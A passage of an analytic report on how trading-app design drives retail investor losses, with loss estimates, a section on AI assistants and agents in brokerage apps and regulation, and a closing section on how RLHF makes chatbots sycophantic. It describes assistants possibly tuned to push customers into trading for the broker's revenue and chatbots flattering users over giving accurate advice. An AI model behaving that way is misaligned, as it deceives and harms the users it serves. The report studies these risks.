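Trading in index options fell by 17 percent in the following months, from about ₹660 billion a day to ₹550 billion, but had risen to ₹820 billion by the six months to March 2026. The number of people with turnover below ₹10,000 a year fell by 37 percent, while the number with turnover above ₹100 million rose by 3 percent. Individuals' combined losses fell by 18 percent in the year to March 2026, mainly because a fifth fewer of them traded. Patankar and Rath don't claim that the rules caused these changes. If the rules did, they worked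 by keeping small traders out, and those who kept trading lost slightly more on average than before.

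## How much of the loss the design causes

Indian options traders lost roughly $9 billion in the year to March 2026, and nobody has measured how much of that they would have lost on plainer apps. Nor has anyone measured this for the herding losses on Robinhood or the large losses in British accounts. Any estimate of how much of the loss the design causes therefore has to combine the studies' measurements with assumptions.

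A simple formula for the harm to users is

H = A × c × ℓ − B,

where A is the amount of activity, c is the share of it that the design causes, ℓ is the loss on each unit of that activity, and B is the value of any benefits the design brings. H is the fall in users' welfare, so it is negative if the benefits are larger than the losses. Suppose customers make 10,000 purchases, alerts prompt a tenth of them, and each of those loses $2. The loss is $2,000. If customers would have paid $500 for the fun of the extra trading, the harm is $1,500.

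The randomized experiments give a rough range for c. If a feature raises trading by a proportion g, the share of the resulting trades that it causes is

c = g / (1 + g).

Badges and confetti raised trading by about 5 percent, which makes c about 5 percent. In Britain, notifications and points raised it by 11 or 12 percent, which makes c about 10 percent. In Canada, points raised it by 39 percent, which makes c 28 percent. These are the low, middle and high values of c in the calculations for herding and options below. Using them assumes that people respond to a feature on a real app as they did with a few dollars at stake, and that the app has only one such feature.

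The formula also uses the loss on the extra trades, but most studies measure the loss on all trades. Trades made on impulse may do worse than average.

### Herding on Robinhood

The 4,884 herding episodes that Barber and colleagues found brought in about 1,100 new holders each. If each of them spent $500, which is an assumption, and lost the average 4.7 percent over twenty trading days, customers lost

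4,884 × 1,100 × $500 × 4.7% ≈ $126 million

in a little over two years. That is about $10 for each of the 13 million customers Robinhood had by May 2020. It had far fewer for most of the period. On an average day customers had about 15 million holdings, and if they had three each, there were about 5 million customers and the loss was about $25 each.

A reasonable high estimate for the size of a purchase is $2,000. Robinhood held $81 billion for its customers when it filed to go public in 2021. That is at most about $6,200 per customer, or about $2,000 per holding if each customer has three.

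| Herding | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| New holdings (measured) | 5.4m | 5.4m | 5.4m |
| Average purchase (assumed) | $200 | $500 | $2,000 |
| Loss on each purchase (measured) | 2.6% | 4.7% | 5.5% |
| Total loss | $28m | $126m | $591m |
| Share the design causes (assumed) | 5% | 10% | 28% |
| Loss the design causes | $1m | $13m | $165m |
| Per customer, with 13 million customers | $0.11 | $1 | $13 |

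The low loss rate covers only the first five trading days and adjusts for each stock's recent returns. The high rate is how far customers trailed the S&P 500 over the whole of an average episode. The low column uses the lowest value for every quantity and the high column uses the highest, so the true figure is unlikely to be near either end.

The Top Movers list brought about 100 extra buyers to companies just above its size cutoff, about a tenth of the buyers in an average episode. The list can't have caused the many episodes that involved companies below the cutoff, although other parts of the app may have contributed to those.

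The calculation counts only the day of the jump and leaves out options and any extra shares that existing holders bought. Barber and colleagues counted 18.7 million buyers and 3.5 million sellers in the weeks around the episodes, so the 5.4 million new holdings may be less than a third of the purchases. But people who sold within a few days escaped part of the fall, and about 40 percent of buyers paid no more than the stock was worth twenty days after the episode.

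Multiplying by c may also understate the design's effect, because each extra buyer raises the price for the others. Suppose the percentage loss is proportional to the number of buyers. The total loss is then proportional to the square of that number, and removing 10 percent of the buyers would reduce it by

1 − 0.9² = 19 percent.

That would raise the middle estimate from $13 million to $24 million. The true figure is probably between the two, since Robinhood's customers weren't the only people pushing up the price.

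### Large losses in Britain

The British accounts allow a broader estimate because they include every product the apps offered. Over seven months, 48 more customers per 1,000 had a large loss on high-feature apps than on low-feature apps. After Gathergood and colleagues accounted for CFD and cryptocurrency use, the difference was 8 per 1,000. If the features caused 30 percent of the gap of 48, the share Chapkovski and colleagues found for trading volume, then about 14 customers per 1,000 had a large loss because of the features.

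The next table also converts the gap in returns on investments sold into money, for someone with the median income on a high-feature app.

| High-feature compared with low-feature apps, over seven months | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption about the features | They caused only the gap left after adjusting for products | They caused 30% of the full gap | They caused the full gap |
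| Extra large losses per 1,000 customers | 8 | 14 | 48 |
| Average reduction in returns | £14 (not distinguishable from zero) | £77 | £255 |

Applying the 30 percent figure to losses is risky because it comes from an experiment that measured how much people traded. A large loss also depends on what they traded, how much they borrowed and how lucky they were. Badges may have little influence on whether someone opens a CFD position with twenty-to-one leverage, but a preset leverage amount could have a lot.

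The 30 percent could also be too low for this purpose. It applies to a gap that includes every difference between the two groups, while the British figures already adjust for age, gender and the age of the account. That adjustment should have removed some of the self-selection, so the features would be responsible for a larger share of what remains.

Nor is 8 in 1,000 a true minimum, because self-selection could account for all of it.

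The trading experiments give another estimate. About 100 in 1,000 customers on high-feature apps had a large loss. If large losses rise in proportion to trading, the features caused about 5, 10 or 28 of those losses for the low, middle and high values of c. The middle figure is close to the other method's 14, but both methods share the weakness of assuming that what is true of trading is true of losses.

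### Options

The total lost on options is easier to find than the amount the apps' design caused. Individuals in India lost about ₹844 billion on options in the year to March 2026.

The total loss for Robinhood's customers has to be estimated from trading volume. The company's revenue implies that they traded about 777 million options contracts in the second quarter of 2026. If each position involved buying a contract and later selling it, that is about 390 million completed trades. *An Anatomy of Retail Option Trading*, by Bogousslavsky and Muravyev, provides an estimate of the loss on each trade. It covers $15 billion of stock and option trades by American retail investors and reports surprisingly small losses on options. According to LeCompte's summary, the data included 2.1 million trades that 5,182 people made between 2020 and 2022. The average option trade lost 0.8 percent, although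 the gap between buying and selling prices was typically 5 to 20 percent.

With an assumed price of $200 a contract, the yearly loss is

390 million × $200 × 0.8% × 4 quarters ≈ $2.5 billion.

The $200 price is a guess, but the actual price is unlikely to be much lower, because Robinhood receives about 88 cents for a purchase and a sale together. A customer who loses 0.8 percent of $200 loses $1.60, which is enough for the market maker to pay Robinhood and keep some. At $100 the customer would lose only 80 cents, less than the market maker pays Robinhood.

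| Yearly loss on options that the design causes | Low (5%) | Middle (10%) | High (28%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, total | ₹42bn | ₹84bn | ₹236bn |
| India, per derivatives trader | ₹5,300 | ₹10,700 | ₹29,900 |
| Robinhood, total | $124m | $249m | $696m |
| Robinhood, per customer | $4 | $9 | $25 |

The Robinhood figures may be too low, because people who link their accounts to a trading journal, as those in the study did, are probably more careful than most. The figures are also averages over all 28.4 million customers. If only one in ten traded options, the middle estimate would be about $88 per options trader.

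Evidence from India suggests that design could cause a much higher share of the losses. *Animal Spirits on Steroids* (Agarwal, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) covers every retail options trade on India's main exchange from 2007 to 2021. Some people used both a traditional broker and a "FinTech" broker, which typically had lower fees, a phone app and suggested strategies. They lost three times as much through the FinTech broker. If the FinTech broker caused the whole difference, it caused two-thirds of the losses they made through it.

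Comparing people with themselves removes fixed differences in skill and temperament, but not differences in what they use each account for. Someone might keep long-term savings with an old broker and open a phone account to gamble. The comparison also combines the effect of the app with that of lower fees. Two-thirds is therefore closer to an upper limit than a best guess, and it applies only to trades through these brokers.

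The estimates for herding, British accounts and options overlap and cover different places and years, so they can't be added together.

### A small average and a few large losses

Most customers lose very little, and the average depends heavily on a small group. In the British data, 77 percent of customers on high-feature apps gained or lost less than 1 percent of their income on the investments they sold.

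Gathergood and colleagues found that customers with five or more of the study's eight warning signs earned less on the investments they sold than customers with none. The gap equaled 32 percent of income, and adjusting for CFD and cryptocurrency use barely changed it. For customers with three or four signs, the gap was 9 percent of income. The table applies these figures to 1,000 customers of a high-feature app, each with the median income.

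| Warning signs | Customers per 1,000 | Shortfall per customer over seven months | Combined shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five or more | 7 | £6,300 | £43,000 |
| Three or four | 56 | £1,700 | £96,000 |

The combined shortfall averages about £139 per customer across all 1,000, though only 63 of them contribute to it. People with this many signs are rare on low-feature apps. Their greater number on high-feature apps would account for about half of the gap in average returns between the two kinds of app.

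A feature could therefore do serious harm while barely changing the average. Suppose it pushed one customer in 1,000 from no warning signs to five or more and affected nobody else. The average loss would be about £6 and the median zero. An experiment like the British regulator's could easily miss the effect, because so few people would be affected and because a gambling habit takes longer than five minutes to develop.

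No one knows how often this happens. The regulator's 2022 survey found that 3.75 percent of app users met the threshold for problem gambling on a questionnaire adapted to investing, compared with 4.1 percent of British gamblers on the original version. Risky scores were more common on apps with more engagement features. About 5 percent of customers on high-feature apps were in financial distress, such as being three months behind on a debt, compared with 2 percent on low-feature apps. But the records don't show whether the distress came before or after the trading, and the rate in the general population was higher, at 8 percent.

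In India, people with little money trade especially heavily. IANS's *88.5 pc of traders under 30 lost money in F&O trading* (2026) reports that low-income traders' activity reached 75 times the value of their portfolios. An average loss of a few thousand rupees matters more to them than to a wealthy trader.

### New investors

The apps' strongest defense is that they bring people into the stock market. Barber and colleagues think Robinhood's many first-time investors are likely to benefit in the long run. The size of the benefit depends on what they buy. Gathergood and colleagues report that in the ten years to January 2025, the S&P 500 returned 187 percent, or about 11 percent a year, while Britain's FTSE 100 returned 21 percent, or about 2 percent a year.

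The design could offset some or all of this loss by bringing in people who would otherwise not have invested. Suppose each of them keeps $2,000 in shares and earns 5 percentage points a year more than in a savings account, a gain of $100. If the design costs the average customer $9 a year, as in the middle estimate for Robinhood's options, the gains equal the losses when about one customer in eleven is such an investor.

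That number seems plausible, but the features that attract investors may not be the ones that make them trade. Free trading and an easy sign-up can bring in someone who has never owned a share, while an alert about a 5 percent price move reaches only people who already have the app. A company could remove the alert and keep most of the new investors, so their gains shouldn't count as a benefit of the alert. A free share for joining is harder to classify, since it recruits people and may also teach them to see investing as a game.

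Agarwal and colleagues report that the number of people in India's stock market rose from 27 million to 92 million between 2019 and 2024, and attribute the rise to digitization and simpler sign-up. But new investors don't always stay with shares. In May 2016 the main exchange introduced weekly options on an index of bank shares. Trading in that index's options jumped, while trading in options on the main share index, which still expired monthly, hardly changed. About 68 percent of those who traded the bank options had not traded them before, and these newcomers then reduced their investments in shares. Retail traders lost ₹135 billion on the bank index's options over the next five years.

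### Enjoyment and gambling

Some customers get enough enjoyment from an app to justify what it costs them. The median customer of a British high-feature app used it for 44 minutes a month. At $9 a year, that would cost about a dollar an hour, which is cheap entertainment. It is much harder to believe that someone who loses £6,300 in seven months gets enough enjoyment to justify the loss.

None of these studies estimates what the enjoyment is worth in money. The closest figure comes from the British experiment, where notifications cost people 3.8p in typing earnings, but that loss may reflect distraction as much as fun.

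Surveys suggest that many people who buy risky investments don't realize they are gambling. Gathergood and colleagues cite one in which half of the people who had bought high-risk investments without advice didn't see losing money as a potential risk. In another, two in five investors regretted buying a "hyped" product. Regret after a loss is partly hindsight, but people who didn't know they could lose money can't have accepted the loss as the price of entertainment.

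Trading may also replace gambling that would have lost people more money. If someone loses £60 on a trading app but would otherwise have lost £100 on a betting site, the app has left them £40 better off. Gathergood and colleagues raise this possibility and report that about 90 percent of British gamblers lost money over a year, as did 96 percent of a large group of American gamblers over five years. Among customers of high-feature apps who sold anything, 55 percent lost money on their sales. These figures cover different periods and don't show how much people lost.

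The gambling figures matter only if people trade instead of betting, and the researchers didn't measure how often this happens. They cite evidence that gamblers are more likely than other people to day-trade and buy cryptocurrencies. That would be expected if people who like gambling both bet and traded.

Speculators do switch to other bets when one becomes less convenient, as two restrictions on Indian options show. In 2015 the regulator tripled the minimum trade in options on the main index. Agarwal and colleagues found that small traders then traded less, but moved to cheaper and riskier options, and their returns fell by 1.5 percent. In 2019 new rules required traders to put up more money for single-company options that were already worth exercising. Trading in those options fell by 70 percent as they neared expiry, while trading in options that would pay out only if the price moved further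 rose by 55 percent.

If people respond to a plainer app by switching to another one, they will still incur some of the losses there. The share of losses that the design causes should then be lower than the experiments suggest, because participants in the experiments have no other app to switch to.

### Who gets the money

Most of what customers lose goes to someone else. When a crowd buys a small company's shares at $12 and the price falls back to $11, the people who sold at $12 keep the difference. Some of those sellers are short sellers, and others are ordinary investors who owned the stock. With options, more of the money goes to professional firms. Quantpedia's *How Retail Loses Money in Option Trading* summarizes a study by de Silva, Smith and So, which found that retail investors lost heavily by bidding up the price of options before companies announced their earnings. Market makers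 took the other side of those trades and gained.

The loss to society is therefore smaller than the loss to users:

loss to society = H − gains to everyone else + resources used up.

The resources include the time customers spend trading and the money professional firms spend competing for their orders. Most of the $126 million lost in herding episodes would cancel out, because other investors received it.

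But counting every dollar equally ignores who gains and who loses. Economists often assume that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to a person's income. On that assumption, $100 loses nine-tenths of its value when it moves from someone who earns $20,000 to someone who earns $200,000. A regulator whose job is to protect customers also has good reason to look at H alone.

The evidence is mixed on whether retail trading helps or harms other investors. Barber and colleagues cite a study by Eaton, Green and colleagues, which found that prices were less volatile and shares easier to trade when Robinhood's app was down. They also cite a study by Ozik, Sadka and Shen, which found that the rise in retail trading during the pandemic generally narrowed bid-ask spreads.

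### Published estimates of the total

The best-known national estimate comes from Taiwan, where researchers had complete trading records. *The Value of Information* (2026) reports that individual investors there lost about 2.3 percent of the stock market's value each year between 1995 and 1999. Only 0.6 percentage points of that came from buying stocks that did worse than the ones they sold. The rest came from commissions, taxes, and moving in and out of the market at bad times. The estimate covers all trading by individuals and predates phone apps. If design had caused a tenth of the loss, that would have been about 0.2 percent of the market's value a year, and less with commission-free trading. The paper found no comparable total for the United States.

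India's government told Parliament that the regulator's measures had helped cause the 18 percent fall in individuals' losses, according to IANS's *SEBI curbs retail F&O losses by 18 pc in FY26* (2026). The fall was about ₹200 billion, more than twice the middle estimate of the loss caused by app design, but the measures changed the contracts rather than the apps.

For the United States, LeCompte's *Retail 0DTE Option Trader Performance* summarizes a study of S&P 500 options that expire the same day. After these options became available every day in May 2022, retail traders lost an average of $358,000 a day, or about $90 million a year. That is a small fraction of the $2.5 billion estimated above for Robinhood's customers alone. The study covers only one type of option on one index, and its data end in February 2023. Retail options trading has grown rapidly since brokers dropped their commissions,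 and the SEC, the American market regulator, says millions of accounts now trade options. Even so, same-day S&P 500 options are among the most popular with retail traders, and the large difference suggests that the Robinhood estimate may be too high.

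## AI assistants inside trading apps and the rules on conflicted software

Robinhood's Top Movers list and its 5 percent alerts follow the same fixed rules for every customer. A broker could instead train a model to predict which message will get a particular person to trade. Brokers have also begun to offer AI assistants, which discuss a customer's investments, and AI agents, which can carry out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step. These products could spare customers some costly mistakes, but they could also lead customers to trade far more.

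### Models that choose the message

In *Ensuring Digital Engagement Practices Responsibly Expand Investment Opportunities*, Tierney (2023) told a committee advising the SEC that confetti is much less worrying than an app that learns which prompts make a customer trade and sends more of them.

A model like this could rank the messages it might send by

expected revenue = p × r,

where p is the estimated chance that this customer will trade after seeing the message and r is what the broker earns from the trade. Suppose a reminder to add to an index fund has a 4 percent chance of producing a trade worth 2 cents to the broker, and an alert about an option has a 2 percent chance of producing one worth 44 cents. The alert wins by 0.88 cents to 0.08, and the customer's likely gain or loss plays no part.

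Personalization can also direct a feature at the people it affects most. In the British regulator's experiment, a leaderboard raised trading by 28 percent among people with low financial literacy and by 1 percent among everyone else. A hypothetical app has 1,000 customers, 130 of them with low literacy, and each customer makes ten trades a month. Showing the leaderboard to 130 customers chosen at random would add about 59 trades a month. Showing it to the 130 who respond most would add 364, all from customers with low literacy. The app wouldn't need data on literacy to do this, because past responses would point it toward the same people.

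A personalized feed raises similar concerns. In Robinhood's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), chief executive Vlad Tenev said that customers had usually found their ideas elsewhere and used the app to place the trade. Tenev wants Robinhood Social, a network where customers post about their trades, to supply ideas as well. Robinhood can check each post against its trading records, which protects readers from invented gains but not from people who post only their winners. At the time of the call, the company was still tuning the algorithm that ranks the posts. It matters whether that algorithm favors posts that inform people or posts that make them trade, because in one of the Canadian experiments a feed of traders' posts shifted trading toward promoted stocks by 12 percent. Feng and colleagues are also concerned that eToro, a broker whose customers can copy other traders, ranks those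 traders by an opaque method.

### What the assistants may do

Robinhood's assistant, Cortex, comes with the $5-a-month Gold membership. More than one million retail investors had used it by June 2026, according to InvestmentNews' *Robinhood brings AI-powered Cortex to RIAs on TradePMR* (2026). It answers questions about the market and the customer's own holdings, and it can fill in an order for shares, which the customer must review and submit. Robinhood says Cortex cannot recommend buying or selling, or predict prices. Under terms dated February 2026, Robinhood may also show unprompted news and personalized content whenever a customer opens the assistant, and may refresh it several times a day.

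An assistant can make a trade more likely without recommending it. *Robinhood Cortex* (Dubovitskiy, Wang and Wang, 2026) explains the system with a sample request: "Find me liquid covered calls to sell. How much can I earn?" The seller of a covered call receives money now for giving another trader the right to buy the seller's shares at a set price, and gives up any gain above that price. To answer, the model looks up data, identifies what is missing and looks that up too. It then displays a few contracts and a follow-up question the customer can tap. Other software screens the request and the answer.

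In this example, the customer asked about options. It would be more troubling if someone asked how to earn more from their savings and the assistant steered them to options. The engineers say they use a set of test questions to compare versions of Cortex, but they don't say whether the scoring rewards accuracy, satisfaction or later trading, so their account doesn't show whether Robinhood optimizes the assistant for engagement.

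Agents can also place trades. Robinhood (2026) opened its platform to outside agents in May 2026, at first only for shares. Customers can connect Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and others to a dedicated account. The agent can see all of the customer's Robinhood accounts but trade only in that one. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, the agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it to, and the customer assumes all the risk.

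In September, Robinhood (2026) announced its own version, Robinhood Agents, which needs no technical setup. The customer names the agent, chooses its model and gives it instructions in plain English. The company planned to add a feature called Loops that would repeat a strategy around the clock.

| | Cortex | Outside agents | Robinhood Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | Early 2026 | May 2026 | Announced September 2026 |
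| Role in trading | Fills in orders for shares | Trades shares, options and cryptocurrencies | Trades within a strategy and limits the customer sets |
| Who approves each trade | The customer | The customer, unless they let the agent act alone | The customer, unless they switch approval off |
| What the customer pays for the AI | $5 a month, as part of Gold | Whatever the AI provider charges | A charge for use, with one model free until the end of 2026 |

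In *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, Roberts (2026) reported that all of Robinhood's roughly 29 million customers would get access to the agents that week, while the company said in its announcement that eligible American customers would get it "soon". The available models included OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Roberts also reported that eToro, Public and Coinbase let customers connect outside agents, but only Robinhood offered an agent for nontechnical customers on a large scale.

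Customers had opened more than 150,000 agentic accounts by late September, up from 70,000 in early July. Roberts wrote that agents were "transacting" nearly 30 million times a day, but Robinhood's figure counts every use of its tools, including price lookups. The figure works out to about 200 uses a day per account and doesn't show how many were trades. An executive told The Information in July that some customers seemed to use their agents mainly for research, while others had agents compete to see which did best.

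Requiring approval by default protects users, since many people never change a default. How well it works depends on how carefully people read each request when they get many in a day. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement* covers a test by its employees and may differ from the public terms. With approval off, automated tasks could run as often as once a minute, and testers accepted that they might not see quotes or disclosures that would normally appear before a trade.

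The test used a model from Anthropic, and Robinhood's contract barred Anthropic from training on the testers' data. If the same is true of the public product, the outside company doesn't train on customers' trades. Any push toward trading would more likely come from what the broker adds, such as instructions, tools, default settings and the choice of what to display.

### Who earns what when an agent trades

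Robinhood charges no commission when an AI agent trades shares or options, and market makers pay it for those orders as they do for others. The Information notes that market makers might pay less for an agent's orders. If agents react to news faster than people do, market makers will find it harder to profit from trading with them. But agents' orders could be worth more to market makers if the agents follow predictable strategies.

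Robinhood's incentive is therefore awkward, because it could earn less per trade if an agent made customers better informed and more if the agent traded often and predictably. Even if agents lowered the payment per trade, Robinhood could earn more overall if customers traded more. If the payment halved but customers traded three times as much, revenue from these payments would rise by half.

Robinhood plans to sell data services for its agents at $5 to $30 a month, after a free first month. At $10 a month, a customer with $1,000 in the account would pay 12 percent of it a year, and the agent would have to earn that much extra for the customer to break even. The same subscription would cost someone with $100,000 about 0.1 percent a year.

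Trading costs could also add up. An agent working overnight can replace a whole portfolio every trading day, which few people would do by hand. At 0.04 percent a switch, as in the earlier example of $100 shares, this would cost about 10 percent of the portfolio a year, before any charge for the model.

Agents also respond more reliably than people. Moss estimated that about 1 percent of the Robinhood customers who owned a stock traded it in the hour after an alert. One of Robinhood's sample instructions for agents is to buy $100 of a stock whenever it falls by 2 percent in a day, and an agent would do so every time. This consistency is an advantage if the rule is sensible, since the agent won't panic or get bored, but an agent with a bad rule will keep repeating the mistake.

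Roberts suggests that many agents could buy or sell the same asset together. They wouldn't need to communicate, because agents using the same model, data and instructions may reach the same conclusion. If 1 percent of the agentic accounts bought the same stock on the same day, they would add 1,500 holders, more than the average herding episode did. The danger is again greatest in small companies. Another of Robinhood's sample instructions is for a portfolio of "little-known tickers across the AI supply chain", and one of the data services it plans to offer detects "viral stocks". But different models and instructions could just as well spread customers' purchases more widely than a single Top Movers list did.

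### Evidence that automated advice can help

Human advice has conflicts of interest too, so it is a fairly low standard for software to beat. Feng and colleagues cite research on Canadian households whose advised portfolios cost about 2.5 percent a year, roughly 1.5 percentage points more than comparable funds that adjust risk to the investor's age. The advisers' own tastes explained more of what clients held than the clients' age or risk tolerance did.

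Robo-advisers, which build and maintain a portfolio from a customer's answers to a questionnaire, usually charge a percentage of the money they manage. That gives them a reason to make the account grow and little reason to trade. But they can still favor their parent company's funds or earn money through their choice of where to send orders. Robinhood's managed service had attracted 285,000 customers and $1.6 billion by late April 2026, or about $5,600 per customer. If the fee were 0.25 percent, the service would earn $14 a year per customer, compared with the $111 a year that Robinhood earns from the average customer's transactions.

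D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2019), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising*, studied customers of an Indian broker who began using an automated tool that suggested a better-balanced portfolio. Customers who had owned only a few stocks ended up with more diversified, less volatile portfolios and better returns. The tool also weakened common habits such as selling winning stocks too early. Customers who were already well diversified gained much less and traded more.

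The same tool therefore helped some customers but mainly made others more active. It also calculated a complete portfolio from a standard formula, whereas a conversational assistant that answers whatever customers ask may just help them carry out a bad idea.

### How to test for a conflict

None of the experiments on alerts, points and badges compares an assistant tuned for engagement with a neutral one. To do so, a broker could randomly divide willing customers into three groups with access to the same investments. One group would have no assistant. Another would have an assistant scored on whether its answers were accurate and whether customers understood them. The last would have an assistant built on the same model but scored on return visits or trades. The results would separate two effects:

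effect of assistance = result with the neutral assistant − result with none

effect of tuning = result with the engagement-tuned assistant − result with the neutral one

An assistant tuned for engagement could leave people better off than if they had no assistant, but with less money than if they had a neutral one. A broker that published only the first comparison would make its product look harmless.

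The researchers would record trades, borrowing, options use, concentration of purchases and returns after all costs, including subscriptions. Afterwards they would tell customers how the company had tuned their assistant and ask whether they wanted to keep it. The answers would address the second test of harm, whether people would reject the influence if they saw it.

Returns vary so much that the groups would have to be large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of d percentage points, each group needs about

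n = 15.7 × σ² / d²

people, where σ is the standard deviation of returns between customers. If σ is 30 points, detecting a difference of 1 point a year takes about 14,000 people in each group, and detecting 0.2 points takes about 350,000. Few universities could recruit that many investors, but a broker with a million users of its assistant could. Trading costs vary less than returns, so a smaller trial could measure them well.

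If the engagement-tuned assistant led many users to buy a small company's shares, their purchases would move the price and affect customers in the other groups who owned those shares. The researchers could reduce this problem by varying which stocks each assistant discussed.

### When a prompt counts as a recommendation

Since 2020 an American rule called Regulation Best Interest has required brokers to act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend an investment. It also covers a series of recommended trades that is excessive as a whole, even if each trade looks reasonable. Tierney argues that prompts can lead customers to "churn" their own accounts, and that this part of the rule could apply to such prompts. But the rule applies only to recommendations, and the traditional rules against churning don't cover accounts that customers direct themselves. Tierney thinks regulators'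 past interpretations allow them to treat some prompts as recommendations, but expects others to fall outside the rule.

Robinhood says that hosting agents is not financial advice. According to Roberts, the company compares an agent's suggestions to what a customer might hear from a friend or find on the internet. The comparison is reasonable for an outside agent that the customer chose, configured and pays for. It is less convincing for an assistant inside the app, because a friend isn't paid when you trade and doesn't decide what you see when you open your account.

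InvestmentNews reported in June 2026 that, according to executives, regulatory constraints still kept AI from directly managing the assets of financial advisers' clients. But a customer without an adviser could already let an AI agent trade, because the law treats the decisions as the customer's own.

FINRA is the body through which American brokers regulate themselves. Its 2026 oversight report said that autonomous agents need new forms of supervision, a few months before Robinhood opened its platform to them, according to Wealth Professional's *AI agents can now trade your stocks*.

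### The SEC's 2023 proposal

In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule that would have avoided the question of what counts as a recommendation. Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025) says the rule was meant to stop firms from using technology to influence investors in ways that benefited the firm and harmed the investors.

The proposal covered brokers and investment advisers and defined technology very broadly. According to *SEC Withdraws Several Proposed Regulations*, the definition included algorithms, models and "similar" methods or processes that optimized for, predicted, guided, forecast or directed investment-related behavior or outcomes. It would have covered a model that chose alerts or an assistant that suggested trades.

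A firm would have had a conflict of interest whenever it used such technology with investors in a way that took the firm's own interest into account. Firms would have had to look for these conflicts, including by testing the technology, and decide whether any put the firm's interest ahead of the investor's. They would have had to eliminate those that did or neutralize their effect, and telling customers about them would not have been enough. Firms would also have needed written procedures and records.

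The model that ranked messages by p × r has a conflict because it uses the broker's revenue directly, which is also why it favors the option alert. The broker could remove r from the formula, but the model would then rank messages by the chance of a trade, which is still closely tied to revenue. To neutralize the conflict properly, the broker might have to rank messages by their expected benefit to the customer, which is much harder to estimate.

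The industry objected strongly. In 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration*, the Insured Retirement Institute, a trade group, criticized the "broad and prescriptive compliance burdens" that the rule would have imposed on the use of technology and data. The complaint about breadth has some merit. The definition, read literally, could include a spreadsheet that projects retirement savings, and a small firm might drop a useful tool to avoid the cost of documenting it. Brokers could also argue that Regulation Best Interest already addressed the worst conduct, though some prompts fall outside it.

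A narrower rule could have covered only software trained or selected to increase trading, visits or revenue. It would have exempted the spreadsheet but still covered the alert model. It would also have given firms a reason to choose a neutral-sounding target, such as customer satisfaction, that they knew rises with trading.

The SEC withdrew the proposal on 12 June 2025, along with 13 others. It stated in *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025) that it did not intend to issue a final rule and would publish a new proposal if it returned to the subject. Swan and Appelman add in *SEC Withdraws 14 Pending Rule Proposals* (2025) that a new proposal would need a new public comment period. Robinhood opened its platform to agents less than a year after the withdrawal.

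### Britain's Consumer Duty

British rules depend less on whether the firm has recommended something. Since July 2023, the Consumer Duty has required financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. They must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and help customers pursue their financial objectives. Under the regulator's guidance, a firm acts in bad faith if, for example, it manipulates customers' emotions or behavioral biases to create demand for a product. A firm can still take advantage of a bias without acting in bad faith, such as by reminding customers to save.

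The duty applies to alerts, badges and AI assistants, and a firm can breach it without any conflict of interest. The SEC's proposal would have required firms to examine the software's aims, while the duty makes them responsible for the software's foreseeable results. This suits a model that has learned to exploit a weakness without being programmed to do so. However, the duty relies on firms to find out how their features affect customers, and the firms that supplied data to Gathergood and colleagues had not tested this by the end of 2022.

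*Trading apps: high-level observations*, a 2025 review of 12 firms by the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, found that all of them showed awareness of the need to use notifications and similar features responsibly. Awareness is a weak standard, because a firm can meet it without measuring whether its notifications make customers poorer. The regulator was more critical of some firms' inadequate checks on whether customers understood high-risk investments. It also told some firms that they might need to reassess whether their pricing gave customers good value.

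The regulator published *Playing the market*, its study of British accounts, alongside the review, and acknowledged that the study did not directly link the apps' features to losses. Without that link, the duty is harder to enforce against a particular feature, since a firm can argue that the harm was not foreseeable. A firm that ran a randomized trial of an assistant and saw customers lose money could no longer make that argument, which could discourage firms from running such trials.

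## How chatbots come to be optimized on approval and return visits

A broker that ranks its alerts by expected revenue has to write that target into the software. A chatbot can end up with a similar target that nobody wrote down, because much of its behavior comes from people's reactions to its answers. Companies can use ratings to train a separate model that scores answers, and can add users' thumbs-up, thumbs-down and emoji reactions to the same training. They can also use live tests to choose which version to keep, and build features around the chatbot that can bring people back.

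### From ratings to a reward model

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing, then trains on examples of good answers. The next stage is usually reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, the developer's software scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists some of the criteria the company uses for scoring: whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules, and whether users like it.

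People can't score every answer that training produces, so developers build a reward model to do it. They show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. The reward model learns to give each answer a number, with a wider gap between two numbers when more people would choose the higher-scoring answer. Developers then train the chatbot to maximize

average of r(x, y) − (1/β) × KL(π, π₀),

where r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x. KL measures how far the trained chatbot, π, has drifted from the original one, π₀. A larger β lets it drift further in pursuit of reward.

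Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they are about to quit their job to sell homemade candles, and asks what it thinks. The chatbot could flatter them by calling the plan brave and inspired, or it could help them by working out that they would have to sell 400 candles a month to match their salary and suggesting they try a weekend market first. Suppose that before this stage of training it gives the flattering answer 20 percent of the time. When raters compare the two answers, 60 percent choose the flattering one, perhaps because it is more pleasant to read and they won't lose any income if the plan fails.

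With only these two answers, training changes the odds of flattery by a simple rule:

new odds = old odds × (0.6 / 0.4)^β.

The old odds of flattery are 1 to 4. After training, the chatbot flatters 27 percent of the time if β is 1 and 65 percent if β is 5. If β is 10, it flatters 94 percent of the time, so a modest majority among the raters is enough to make flattery nearly constant. If 60 percent of the raters had preferred the useful answer, the same training would have almost eliminated the flattery.

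*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out the general conditions under which reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a chatbot more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Gentle training increases sycophancy if agreeing with a mistaken user earns a higher average reward than correcting them. Harder training gives more weight to the highest scores, so a few flattering answers with exceptional scores can be enough to increase sycophancy even if corrections score better on average. The effect nearly disappears on questions where the original model almost always gives the same answer, whatever the user believes.

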